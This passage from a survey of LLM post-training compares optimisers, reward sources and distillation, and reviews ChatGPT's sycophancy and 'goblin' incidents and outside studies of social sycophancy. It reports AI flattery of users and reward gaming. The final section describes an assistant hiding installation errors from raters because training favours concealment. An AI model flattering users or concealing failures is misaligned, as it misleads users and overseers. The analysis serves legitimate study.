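| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | none | human feedback, written principles |
| Gemini 2.5 | June 2025 | none | automatic checks, AI judges |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Moonshot's own objective | automatic checks, the model's own judgements against rubrics |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | none | only partly described |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | DPO, then GRPO variant | comparisons, automatic checks, AI judge |
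| GLM-5 | February 2026 | GRPO variant, then distillation | rules, learned reward models, AI judges |
| Mellum 2 | May 2026 | GRPO variant | automatic checks |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | GRPO, then distillation | automatic checks, the model's own judgements against rubrics |

### What the name of an optimiser leaves out

Two models trained with an optimiser of the same name can have been trained with different update rules. Zhipu used two rules for GLM-5 alone. In the reasoning stage, it divided each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as in the original GRPO. For agentic tasks, the published objective subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation.

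The reasoning stage also needed fixes unrelated to the reward. Developers usually generate responses with one program and compute updates with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Zhipu drops a token from the update when the two probabilities differ by more than a factor of two. It also found that the component that selects which earlier tokens the model attends to had to give the same result every time for the same input. Performance collapsed after a few training steps with faster versions that gave varying results. Someone comparing optimisers could easily mistake such a fault for a weakness of the loss.

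Kimi K2 learned from neither PPO's objective nor GRPO's. For each prompt, the previous policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ writes $K$ responses, and training minimises the average over all prompts of

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(\tau\,\ell_i - (R_i - \bar{R})\big)^2, \qquad \ell_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\bar{R}$ is the average reward of the group and $\tau$ is a positive constant. A response's term is zero when its log-ratio $\ell_i$ equals $(R_i - \bar{R})/\tau$. Suppose two responses score 0.9 and 0.2, and $\tau$ is 0.5. The average is 0.55, so the targets are +0.7 and −0.7, and training aims to double the probability of the better response and halve that of the worse one. Two responses with nearly equal scores would hardly change, whereas GRPO would push them apart as hard as any other pair.

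This objective has a finite target, like IPO's loss. But it measures change from the previous policy rather than from a frozen reference model, so over many rounds the policy could move far from where it started. Moonshot also adds a loss on hand-picked examples to prevent forgetting, much as OpenAI mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's updates.

### Distillation as the last step

For GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, the last stage of training does not use the original rewards. In *on-policy distillation*, the model being trained (the student) writes a response, and a finished model (the teacher) computes how likely it would have been to write each token. Zhipu keeps its reinforcement learning program and replaces the advantage of each token with

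$$\hat{A}_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 20% and the teacher gave it 60%, the advantage is +1.10. If the student gave it 50% and the teacher 5%, the advantage is −2.30. Each token therefore gets its own score, while GRPO gives every token in a response the same score.

Zhipu trained GLM-5 in stages with different goals, which can gradually erode skills from earlier stages. It uses distillation to recover those skills, with earlier versions of the same model as teachers.

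DeepSeek uses distillation to combine specialist models. It trained separate models for fields such as mathematics and coding, each with SFT and then GRPO, and distilled more than ten teachers into one student. Distillation replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its previous model. To make the updates less noisy, DeepSeek compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, not only for the token the student wrote.

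GRPO only partly explains DeepSeek-V4's behaviour. Distillation can pass on habits that the teachers acquired through GRPO, but the final behaviour also depends on how much weight each of the more than ten teachers has and on which prompts DeepSeek uses. None of the controlled comparisons of PPO, GRPO and DPO in earlier sections included distillation.

### Constitutional AI

Developers changed the source of the reward as well as the optimiser. In InstructGPT, human labellers supplied all the preferences. *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) replaced human judgements of harmfulness with those of an AI model guided by a short list of written principles.

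The method begins with a model that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless. Researchers give it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, which it often gives. They then show the model its own answer with a principle picked at random from a list of 16, and ask it to criticise the answer using that principle and then rewrite it to remove the problem. They can repeat this several times with different principles. Finally, they fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, together with ordinary helpful ones.

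In the reinforcement learning phase, the fine-tuned model generates two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model receives the prompt, both answers and a principle, and chooses the better answer, A or B. The probabilities it assigns to the two options serve as the label. Bai and colleagues mix these AI labels with human comparisons for helpfulness, train a reward model on the mixture, and run reinforcement learning as in Anthropic's earlier RLHF work, which used PPO.

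Using probabilities as labels keeps the ideal reward gap between two responses finite, whereas all-or-nothing labels make it infinite. If the judge gives response A an 80% chance of being better, the ideal gap is $\ln 4$, or about 1.4 points. When the judge reasoned before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, so the team limited them to between 40% and 60%, which caps the ideal gap at about 0.4 points.

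Crowdworkers rated the resulting model as less harmful than Anthropic's earlier RLHF models at a similar level of helpfulness. It was also less evasive, because it tended to explain its objection to a request where earlier models had declined to engage. Some over-trained models became preachy or added the same comforting phrases to most of their answers.

This is useful evidence that the source of the preferences affects behaviour, because Anthropic changed that source but kept its reinforcement learning procedure, and users would have noticed the difference. The new model also started from different fine-tuning, so the change in preferences may not explain all of the difference. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, add that AI feedback makes labelling much cheaper but doesn't reduce the computation that reinforcement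 learning requires.

### From lists of principles to long specifications

Anthropic's constitution has grown from a list of principles into a long document. The January 2026 version mostly explains why Anthropic wants certain behaviour, and keeps firm rules for a few extreme cases. Anthropic writes that Claude uses the document to generate training data, including conversations, responses that fit the document's values, and rankings of possible responses. The constitution can therefore influence both the responses Claude is trained to imitate and the rewards used in its training. Anthropic has not disclosed how much of the training data is generated from the constitution.

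OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, first published in May 2024. It describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave after training, though a model can fall short of it. OpenAI's own rules take priority over instructions from a developer who builds on the model, and the developer's instructions take priority over the user's. The Model Spec also includes an instruction not to be sycophantic. The document alone doesn't show how OpenAI turns its text into rewards.

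### Deliberative alignment

*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes a training method meant to get a model that reasons before answering to recall and apply the relevant safety policy without having it in the prompt.

The developers began with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. They gave it prompts, each with the policy for that kind of request, and asked it to reason with the policy before answering. A judge model that also had the policy scored the results, and the developers kept those that scored well. They then removed the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the requests, reasoning and answers. The model has to learn the policy's content because the reasoning refers to a policy it can no longer see.

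In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model answered safety-related prompts and the judge, again given the policy, supplied the reward. In this stage the team showed the judge the answer but not the reasoning, because rewarding reasoning directly might teach the model to write reasoning that looks good but conceals its real plan. Neither stage required people to write or label answers. The paper describes the reward in detail but does not name the optimiser.

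OpenAI used the method for its o1 models. o1 resisted attempts to trick it into harmful answers better than GPT-4o did, and it also refused fewer harmless requests, although those two goals usually conflict. But o1 also differs from GPT-4o in how it reasons, so this comparison doesn't show how much the safety training contributed. OpenAI got better evidence by testing the training stages separately. Including safety data in only the fine-tuning stage or only the reinforcement learning stage gave results between those of no safety training and those of the full method.

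### Rubrics and AI judges

A rubric applies the same idea to a single prompt by listing what a good answer should contain. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports with GRPO, gives a typical formula. An AI judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4, a program rescales the scores to between 0 and 1, and the reward is their weighted average:

$$R_{\text{rubric}}(y) = \frac{\sum_r w_r\, s_r(y)}{\sum_r w_r}$$

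Here $s_r(y)$ is the rescaled score of response $y$ on criterion $r$, and $w_r$ is the weight of that criterion. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 and judge's scores of 4, 2 and 0, the reward is $(3 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.5 + 0)/6$, or 0.67. This rubric score makes up half of the total reward. Formatting and citations account for 20% each and the use of search for 10%. A report that fails every criterion but is otherwise perfect gets 0.5, as much as one that meets every criterion and fails everything else. If all the reports in a group tie on the rubric, formatting could decide the ranking, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would make the update for a small difference in formatting as large as the update for a big one.

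Rubric rewards are cheap to try. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a run in which the AI judge cost about $12. The run trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on about 320 prompts, each with around seven yes-or-no criteria. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the last two. Over-optimisation against the judge would have raised this score, so the drop looks more like an unstable run.

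Some developers use the policy as its own judge, which Song traces to earlier work on self-rewarding models. For tasks that a program can't check, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model, which outputs a single number, with DeepSeek-V4 itself, which reasons about each response and scores it against a rubric. DeepSeek also trains this judging ability with reinforcement learning, and reports that the approach gives better results with only a small, varied set of human annotations. But DeepSeek also replaced its final reinforcement learning stage in the same release, so readers can't tell from the finished model how much the new judge contributed.

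Kimi K2 also judges its own answers, comparing them in pairs against several rubrics. One set describes the general qualities Moonshot wants, and another is meant to prevent reward gaming and includes a rule against opening an answer with praise for the user or the question. Moonshot concedes in an appendix to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* that its rubrics may favour answers that sound confident even where the question is ambiguous. It expects this side effect because of the reward, and would expect it whatever the optimiser.

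AI judges are biased towards their own model family. Using a judge from another family would avoid this, but that isn't an option when a model grades itself. Moonshot instead keeps training the judge on problems with checkable answers, which should help it recognise errors of fact and logic. It is less clear why this would make it better at judging essays or replies to an upset user.

Zhipu combines three kinds of reward for general chat, on the grounds that each has a different weakness. Rules are precise but cover few qualities. Learned reward models give steady scores but are easier to exploit than AI judges, whose scores are noisier. Zhipu also uses answers by skilled human writers, because it found that training only on model-written text tends to produce wordy, formulaic answers.

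### Checks alongside chat rewards

Developers first used verifiable rewards for mathematics and code, and now also use them for qualities that matter in conversation. In Kimi K2's training, a program checks whether an answer meets a required length or style, and an AI judge assesses instructions that need interpretation. A further check looks for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. Another model looks for factual claims that the supplied text does not support. For safety, one model writes prompts intended to provoke harmful answers, Kimi K2 responds, and a judge marks each response pass or fail.

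*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tests a reward that combines a rubric, an overall score and code checks on about 13,000 prompts for writing, decision support and following instructions. The combined reward led to higher scores on IFEval than the rubric alone, the overall score alone, or the two together. IFEval consists of instructions that a program can check, such as word limits, so a reward that includes the same kind of check has an advantage on it, and the result doesn't show that the answers were better written.

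Developers also use the reward to control response length. Moonshot sets a maximum number of tokens for each type of task, cuts off answers that exceed it and penalises them. DeepSeek used the same optimiser, GRPO, to train separate versions of DeepSeek-V4 with different length penalties and limits, to obtain modes that reason briefly or at length.

How developers handle interrupted responses during training can affect the length of the model's responses. On a large cluster, other jobs or hardware faults often interrupt a response. *DeepSeek-V4* warns that if interrupted responses are restarted from scratch, short ones are more likely to finish, and the model learns to write shorter responses. DeepSeek saves each token as the model writes it, so that an interrupted response can continue where it stopped. Few studies that compare optimisers report how they handled interruptions.

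### Crediting behaviour to a method

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained its September 2026 model with ordinary SFT, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, and no new algorithm. DeepSeek put its effort into generating tasks and simulated environments for training, and credits these with "essentially all of the observed gains" from this procedure. It concludes that, at present, work on data produces much larger gains than work on new algorithms.

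DeepSeek's experience is a good reason to take its view seriously, and practitioners who rank data above algorithms share that view. But DeepSeek held the optimiser fixed, so its result shows that better data can bring large improvements without a better optimiser, not that changing the optimiser would have had little effect. Its published training curves are also for coding agents, so they provide little evidence about tone, flattery or refusals in chat.

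Most technical reports are good evidence of what a developer did, and often of why, but weaker evidence of what each part of the training achieved. A developer preparing a release changes many parts at once and has little reason to devote a large training run to isolating the effect of one. Meta's switch to DPO and DeepSeek's switch to distillation show that each company found the newer method worth using, but cost may have mattered as much as the effect on behaviour.

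Developers of closed assistants describe their training incompletely. OpenAI discloses in the GPT-5 system card that it scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. This detail about the training target is valuable, but outsiders would also need to know the optimiser, the strength of optimisation and the weight of that score among the other rewards to work out how much each contributed to the result.

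If a tester finds that Claude contradicts users more often than ChatGPT does, they can't attribute the difference to PPO, GRPO or any other optimiser. The two assistants differ in their pretraining, written principles, labellers, AI judges and the instructions they receive at the start of each conversation, while their optimisers may or may not differ much. A fully open training recipe such as Olmo 3's makes a proper test possible, because anyone with enough computing power can rerun it with a different optimiser and keep everything else the same.

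## Evidence from assistants in use: two ChatGPT failures and outside tests

Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain ChatGPT with a different optimiser and compare the results. But OpenAI has twice traced unwanted behaviour in ChatGPT to its training and published an explanation, for excessive flattery in 2025 and for too many mentions of goblins in 2026. Outside researchers have also measured how readily commercial assistants take the user's side.

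### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its first, brief explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a much more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

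OpenAI prepares such updates by testing many small changes to training separately and then combining them in one model. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

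OpenAI hasn't disclosed what the primary signal measures or how much weight each reward had. An example shows why the weights matter. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the reference model agrees 40% of the time and corrects the user 60% of the time. The primary reward scores the correction one point higher, the user-feedback reward scores agreement one point higher, and the total is a weighted average of the two. If the primary reward has 55% of the weight, the correction leads by 0.1 points, and at β = 0.1 the best policy agrees 20% of the time. If the primary reward has 45% of the weight, agreement leads by 0.1 points, and with the same optimiser and β the best policy agrees 64% of the time.

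### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before launch. Its automated behaviour tests gave good results, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The update had been trained partly on the same kind of ratings, so the test measured something close to the training target and was poorly suited to detecting over-optimisation.

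Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Their hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and several were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. That night, to reduce the flattery quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

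OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as possible reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its pre-launch checks, give more weight to testers' impressions and let some users try certain updates early. It was also revising how it uses feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction counts for more.

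### Goblins

The second case concerns a harmless habit, but OpenAI documented its cause better. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Both words were still rare enough that nobody was alarmed.

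The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, mostly in metaphors. They were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style whose system prompt asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with the personality as without it.

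The prompt explained part of this, since it asked for playful language. To look for a further cause in training, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it tended to score the responses with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

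This comparison is close to the mean-gap condition of Shapira and colleagues, under which weak optimisation makes a behaviour more common if responses that show it get a higher average reward. However, the 76.2% figure is a share of datasets and doesn't give the size of the advantage. It also doesn't show that the reward favoured the words themselves, because responses with goblins may have been more playful in other ways. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same responses and scoring them again, but it reports no such test.

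### How the habit spread

OpenAI gave the Nerdy reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, but creature words also became more common in responses written without that prompt. OpenAI found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion during training. We would expect this if training had made these words more probable in general, since the same parameters produce text under every prompt. If goblins appeared in one response in 100 with the prompt and one in 10,000 without it, and both rates tripled, the second increase would be easy to overlook.

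OpenAI also describes a second route, through supervised fine-tuning, where developers often reuse a model's responses as training examples. If a reward has made goblins more common, some of those responses will mention them, and training on these makes goblins even more common in the next round of responses. In the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

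OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. The company also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered examples containing them out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already begun training, and employees noticed the goblins as soon as OpenAI tested it in Codex. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress them. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

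### What OpenAI's accounts can establish

In both cases, OpenAI blames a reward it had added for a sensible purpose. Material from earlier use or training also fed back into the model, namely users' ratings in 2025 and the model's own responses in 2026. Apart from making quick changes to prompts and the rollback, OpenAI responded by changing rewards, data and testing. OpenAI neither blames nor names the optimiser in either account.

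This doesn't show that the optimiser was unimportant. OpenAI was explaining why one version of ChatGPT behaved differently from the previous one. If OpenAI used the same optimiser for both, the optimiser can't explain the difference, but it could still have affected how strongly the model responded to the new reward.

For example, if the goblins tended to appear in responses that scored well for their humour, RLOO and GRPO would have reinforced the goblins along with the humour, while PPO's critic could, in principle, have credited the humour alone. If the reward favoured the word "goblin" itself, PPO would have reinforced it too. OpenAI hasn't published enough to tell which happened.

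The rollback of GPT-4o is good evidence that the update caused the flattery, but because it undid every change at once, it doesn't show how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. To find that out, OpenAI would have had to train the same update without the reward, and it reports no such run. Within a week of the rollback, it wrote an "early assessment" of what it believed had gone wrong. It also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

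The evidence about goblins is stronger because OpenAI inspected the reward and measured the habit during training, though it doesn't report training a model without the Nerdy reward for comparison. Mentions of goblins fell after OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, which is weak support for the diagnosis. Two-thirds of the mentions had come from users of that personality, so withdrawing it would have removed most of them even if the trained model had stayed the same. A better test would be whether the habit disappears from later models trained without the reward and on filtered data, but OpenAI published its account before it had such results.

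Companies also choose which of their failures to explain. The goblin failure is easy for OpenAI to discuss, and blaming a faulty reward is reassuring because a reward can be fixed. OpenAI's admission that it launched the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts is more credible than a flattering detail, since it reflects badly on the company. But outsiders cannot check either diagnosis without the rewards and training data.

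### How often assistants approve of what users did

Outside tests suggest that milder forms of sycophancy are normal, although OpenAI treated the GPT-4o update as an exception. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested 11 models on more than 11,000 prompts. It studied "social sycophancy", its term for excessive approval of the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can show this while contradicting the user, for example by telling someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" that they did what was right for them.

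The prompts came from three sources. There were 3,027 requests for advice on personal matters, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as forging a signature. The team chose only Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong. For the advice questions and the harmful acts, an AI judge classified the responses, and the measure was

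$$\text{endorsement rate} = \frac{\text{responses that explicitly approve}}{\text{responses that explicitly approve or disapprove}}$$

The models endorsed the user's action in about 87% of the advice cases, more than twice the 39% rate among human advisers. They sided with the Reddit posters in 51% of cases and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. Cheng and colleagues summarise these results as 49% more endorsement than humans give, where the 49% is a difference in percentage points.

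The formula leaves out the majority of responses, which were neutral or approved only implicitly. The median model's rate is based on 885 of the 3,027 advice questions and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful acts. The study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that models still endorsed far more than humans did when the team counted the excluded responses in various ways.

The human baseline on the Reddit posts is 0% because the team selected posts with a verdict against the author. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected in a letter to *Science* that highly rated online comments may not represent real social life, where people flatter one another too. Cheng and colleagues replied that no single baseline is ideal, that theirs represents the judgement of outsiders with no stake in the conflict, and that they got similar results with paid online raters. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*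 (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes both the letter and the reply. A friend might well have been gentler than a stranger on Reddit, but many people turn to an assistant for an outsider's view.

The preprint's tests ran between March and August 2025 on models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and several open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The version of GPT-4o tested dated from November 2024, so the thumbs-up reward added in April 2025 can't explain that model's results.

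### What approval does to users

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, people imagined they had written a Reddit post, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of the poster's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, participants rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour.

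| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair | 
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare people who received approval with people who received disapproval. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. A warm style made no significant difference to how people judged themselves. Telling people that an AI had written the reply made them trust it less, but it also made no significant difference to how they judged themselves.

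An important limit of the comparison is that it included no balanced chatbot. In the live chat, Cheng and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to treat the user's actions either as justified and morally acceptable or as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the gap may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot, which could have persuaded people to apologise for things that were not their fault. The approving chatbot is realistic, since the team checked that it endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do.

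Participants nevertheless preferred the approving responses, rating them 9 to 15% higher for quality and trusting their source more. In the live chat, they were also 13% more willing to return with similar questions. They often described approving chatbots as objective or fair. Stanford University's report on the study (2026) suggests that users may miss the flattery because models seldom tell them outright that they are right. For example, when a user asked about having deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, one model called this "unconventional" and credited the user with a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

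These preferences affect training whenever users' ratings become a reward, as they did in the GPT-4o update. Cheng and colleagues think such ratings have probably already pushed deployed models towards approval. This is a conjecture, because they didn't train a model or compare versions from before and after preference training.

### Newer models, and the app against the API

Most outside tests use a model's API, which lets developers send it prompts from their own programs. The public mostly uses an app or website, where the company may add its own system prompt, memory or safety filters. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) sent the same prompts to four newer assistants through both the API and the app or website.

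Three tests used 1,000 Reddit posts whose posters Reddit had judged to be in the wrong. They measured whether a model validates the user, softens criticism, and accepts the user's framing of the situation. A fourth test used another 1,000 conflicts, each told once from each side, and required a verdict of guilty or not guilty. A model that finds the narrator not guilty both times has contradicted itself to please whoever is asking. This test needs no AI judge and doesn't depend on Reddit's verdict being right. The table combines all four measures.

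| Assistant | Through the API | In the app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Three of the four assistants were more sycophantic in the app than through the API. DeepSeek was the exception because of the fourth test, where it cleared both sides in 82.3% of conflicts through the API but only 43.0% in the app. Klem and Peters got nearly the same results when they repeated each app prompt in fresh conversations and when they removed most of the randomness from the API responses.

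These rates can't be compared with the 49 points of Cheng and colleagues, because the measures differ. Validation and gentle criticism can also be appropriate, so a high score isn't always a fault. Klem and Peters couldn't tell which feature of the apps caused the gap. But if the app and the API ran the same trained model, something added after training changed ChatGPT's score by 18 points, which is more than many of the differences between optimisers in controlled experiments.

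Studies disagree on whether assistants are becoming more sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plots models by release date and finds no significant trend since 2024, though all of them gave participants more supporting than opposing considerations. Vladimir Gubailovsky reports in the Russian magazine *TechInsider* that a Stanford study found sycophancy had grown, while almost half of the other weaknesses it examined had faded. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* also finds that chatbots deliberately made more sycophantic did not polarise people's choices, so the effects that Cheng and colleagues measured may not extend to every kind of decision.

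Some of the disagreement probably arises because researchers count different things. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) scored open praise in long conversations with a simulated user. According to Klem and Peters's summary, GPT-4o averaged 1.98 through the API and 1.66 in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 averaged about 0.8 in both. Open praise may therefore have declined in OpenAI's models even though ChatGPT still often accepts a user's account of a quarrel.

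Informal tests are even harder to interpret. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, and it agreed in part. In a new conversation, the journalist said that social media had made people lonelier, and ChatGPT replied "Broadly, yes". These answers are consistent both with a shift towards the user's view and with a model that always favoured the second claim.

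### Why a finished assistant doesn't reveal the cause

An outside test measures the combined effect of pretraining, SFT, preference training, any further reinforcement learning and the company's system prompt. Very different combinations of these can produce the same score. To tell them apart, researchers need the *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved after each stage, and these are public only for some open models.

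*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested the checkpoints of three such models for three kinds of sycophancy: abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, echoing the user's opinions, and the social sycophancy that Cheng and colleagues studied. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards after DPO, and SmolLM3 used a method related to DPO. The figures are percentages.

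| Behaviour | Model | Pretrained | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Echoing opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
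| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 both end up echoing users' opinions 93.5% of the time. Most of Tülu 3's increase after SFT came during DPO, while most of OLMo 3's came during the reinforcement learning that followed DPO. Testing only the finished models would not reveal this difference.

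Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. After SFT, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Yang and colleagues therefore argue that pretraining and SFT are the main causes, and that developers' choice of training data is more to blame than human preferences.

Their results are a strong reason not to assume that RLHF made an assistant sycophantic, but they don't rule out preference training as a cause in general. All three models learned from fixed sets of preference pairs, so the study doesn't test a policy that keeps generating responses and receives rewards for pleasing users. The stages are also less separate than the table suggests. Developers often fine-tune on responses written by existing models, as OpenAI says it does. A model that imitates an assistant trained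 on human preferences may acquire that assistant's flattery during SFT, before it is trained on any comparisons.

Other studies of checkpoints reach different conclusions about where sycophancy arises. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used a different measure of agreement and found that it more than doubled in OLMo 3 7B during DPO, then stayed level during reinforcement learning. The increase depended on which models had written the pairs, and a trained model's sycophancy could be predicted from that of the models that wrote the chosen and rejected responses. DPO may therefore be passing on sycophancy from those models, much as the reuse of old responses passed on the goblins.

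Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 checkpoints from five model families in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. The tendency to give up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from pretrained models but present in every model with further training. That seems to contradict the first three rows of the table, where the pretrained models gave way most often. Differences in how the teams prompted pretrained models may explain some of the discrepancy, because a pretrained model doesn't reliably take part in a conversation and may change its answer for reasons unrelated to the user's objection.

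Even these studies trace behaviour only to a stage of training, not to an optimiser, because each stage changes both the data and the training rule. For ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, only the developers have the checkpoints needed to do even that.

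## The objection that preferences are the wrong target

OpenAI blamed a reward in both of its explanations for ChatGPT's lapses, and an optimiser that followed those rewards more closely would probably have made the lapses worse. Some critics of RLHF go further and argue that human preferences are a poor target however carefully a developer collects them, and that no optimiser can make up for this.

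### Which problems a better method could fix

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, classify 13 problems as tractable and 10 as fundamental. Better practice within RLHF could reasonably address the tractable problems, but overcoming the fundamental ones would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. For example, careless rating is tractable because better working conditions and quality checks can reduce it. People's vulnerability to being misled is fundamental because training itself pushes the policy to find whatever misleads them.

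They class the difficulty of optimising a policy well as tractable, and expect progress in reinforcement learning to help. Eight of the ten fundamental problems on their list concern the feedback or the reward model. The other two concern the policy's behaviour outside its training conditions and its incentive to seek power. By this classification, a perfect optimiser would leave nearly all the fundamental problems unchanged.

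The labels depend partly on what counts as RLHF, and Casper and colleagues call the distinction soft. They add that disagreement among people limits AI alignment in general, so replacing RLHF would not remove it.

### Work that raters cannot check

Casper and colleagues class missing information as tractable, because a developer can show raters everything the policy saw. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when raters see only part of what the policy saw. In its main example, an assistant installs software by typing commands, and the rater reads a log of the results. The assistant can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. An empty log may then mean that the assistant skipped the installation, or that the installation failed and the error messages were hidden.

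Suppose raters value a skipped installation at 0, a visible failure at −5 and a hidden failure at −6, which is worse because the user doesn't know that anything is wrong. If raters think an empty log has a 10% chance of concealing a failure and otherwise means the installation was skipped, they value it at −0.6. The assistant scores −5 for a failure that appears in the log and −0.6 for one that doesn't, so training favours hiding failures. Showing the error would score higher only if raters thought the chance of concealment was above 83%.

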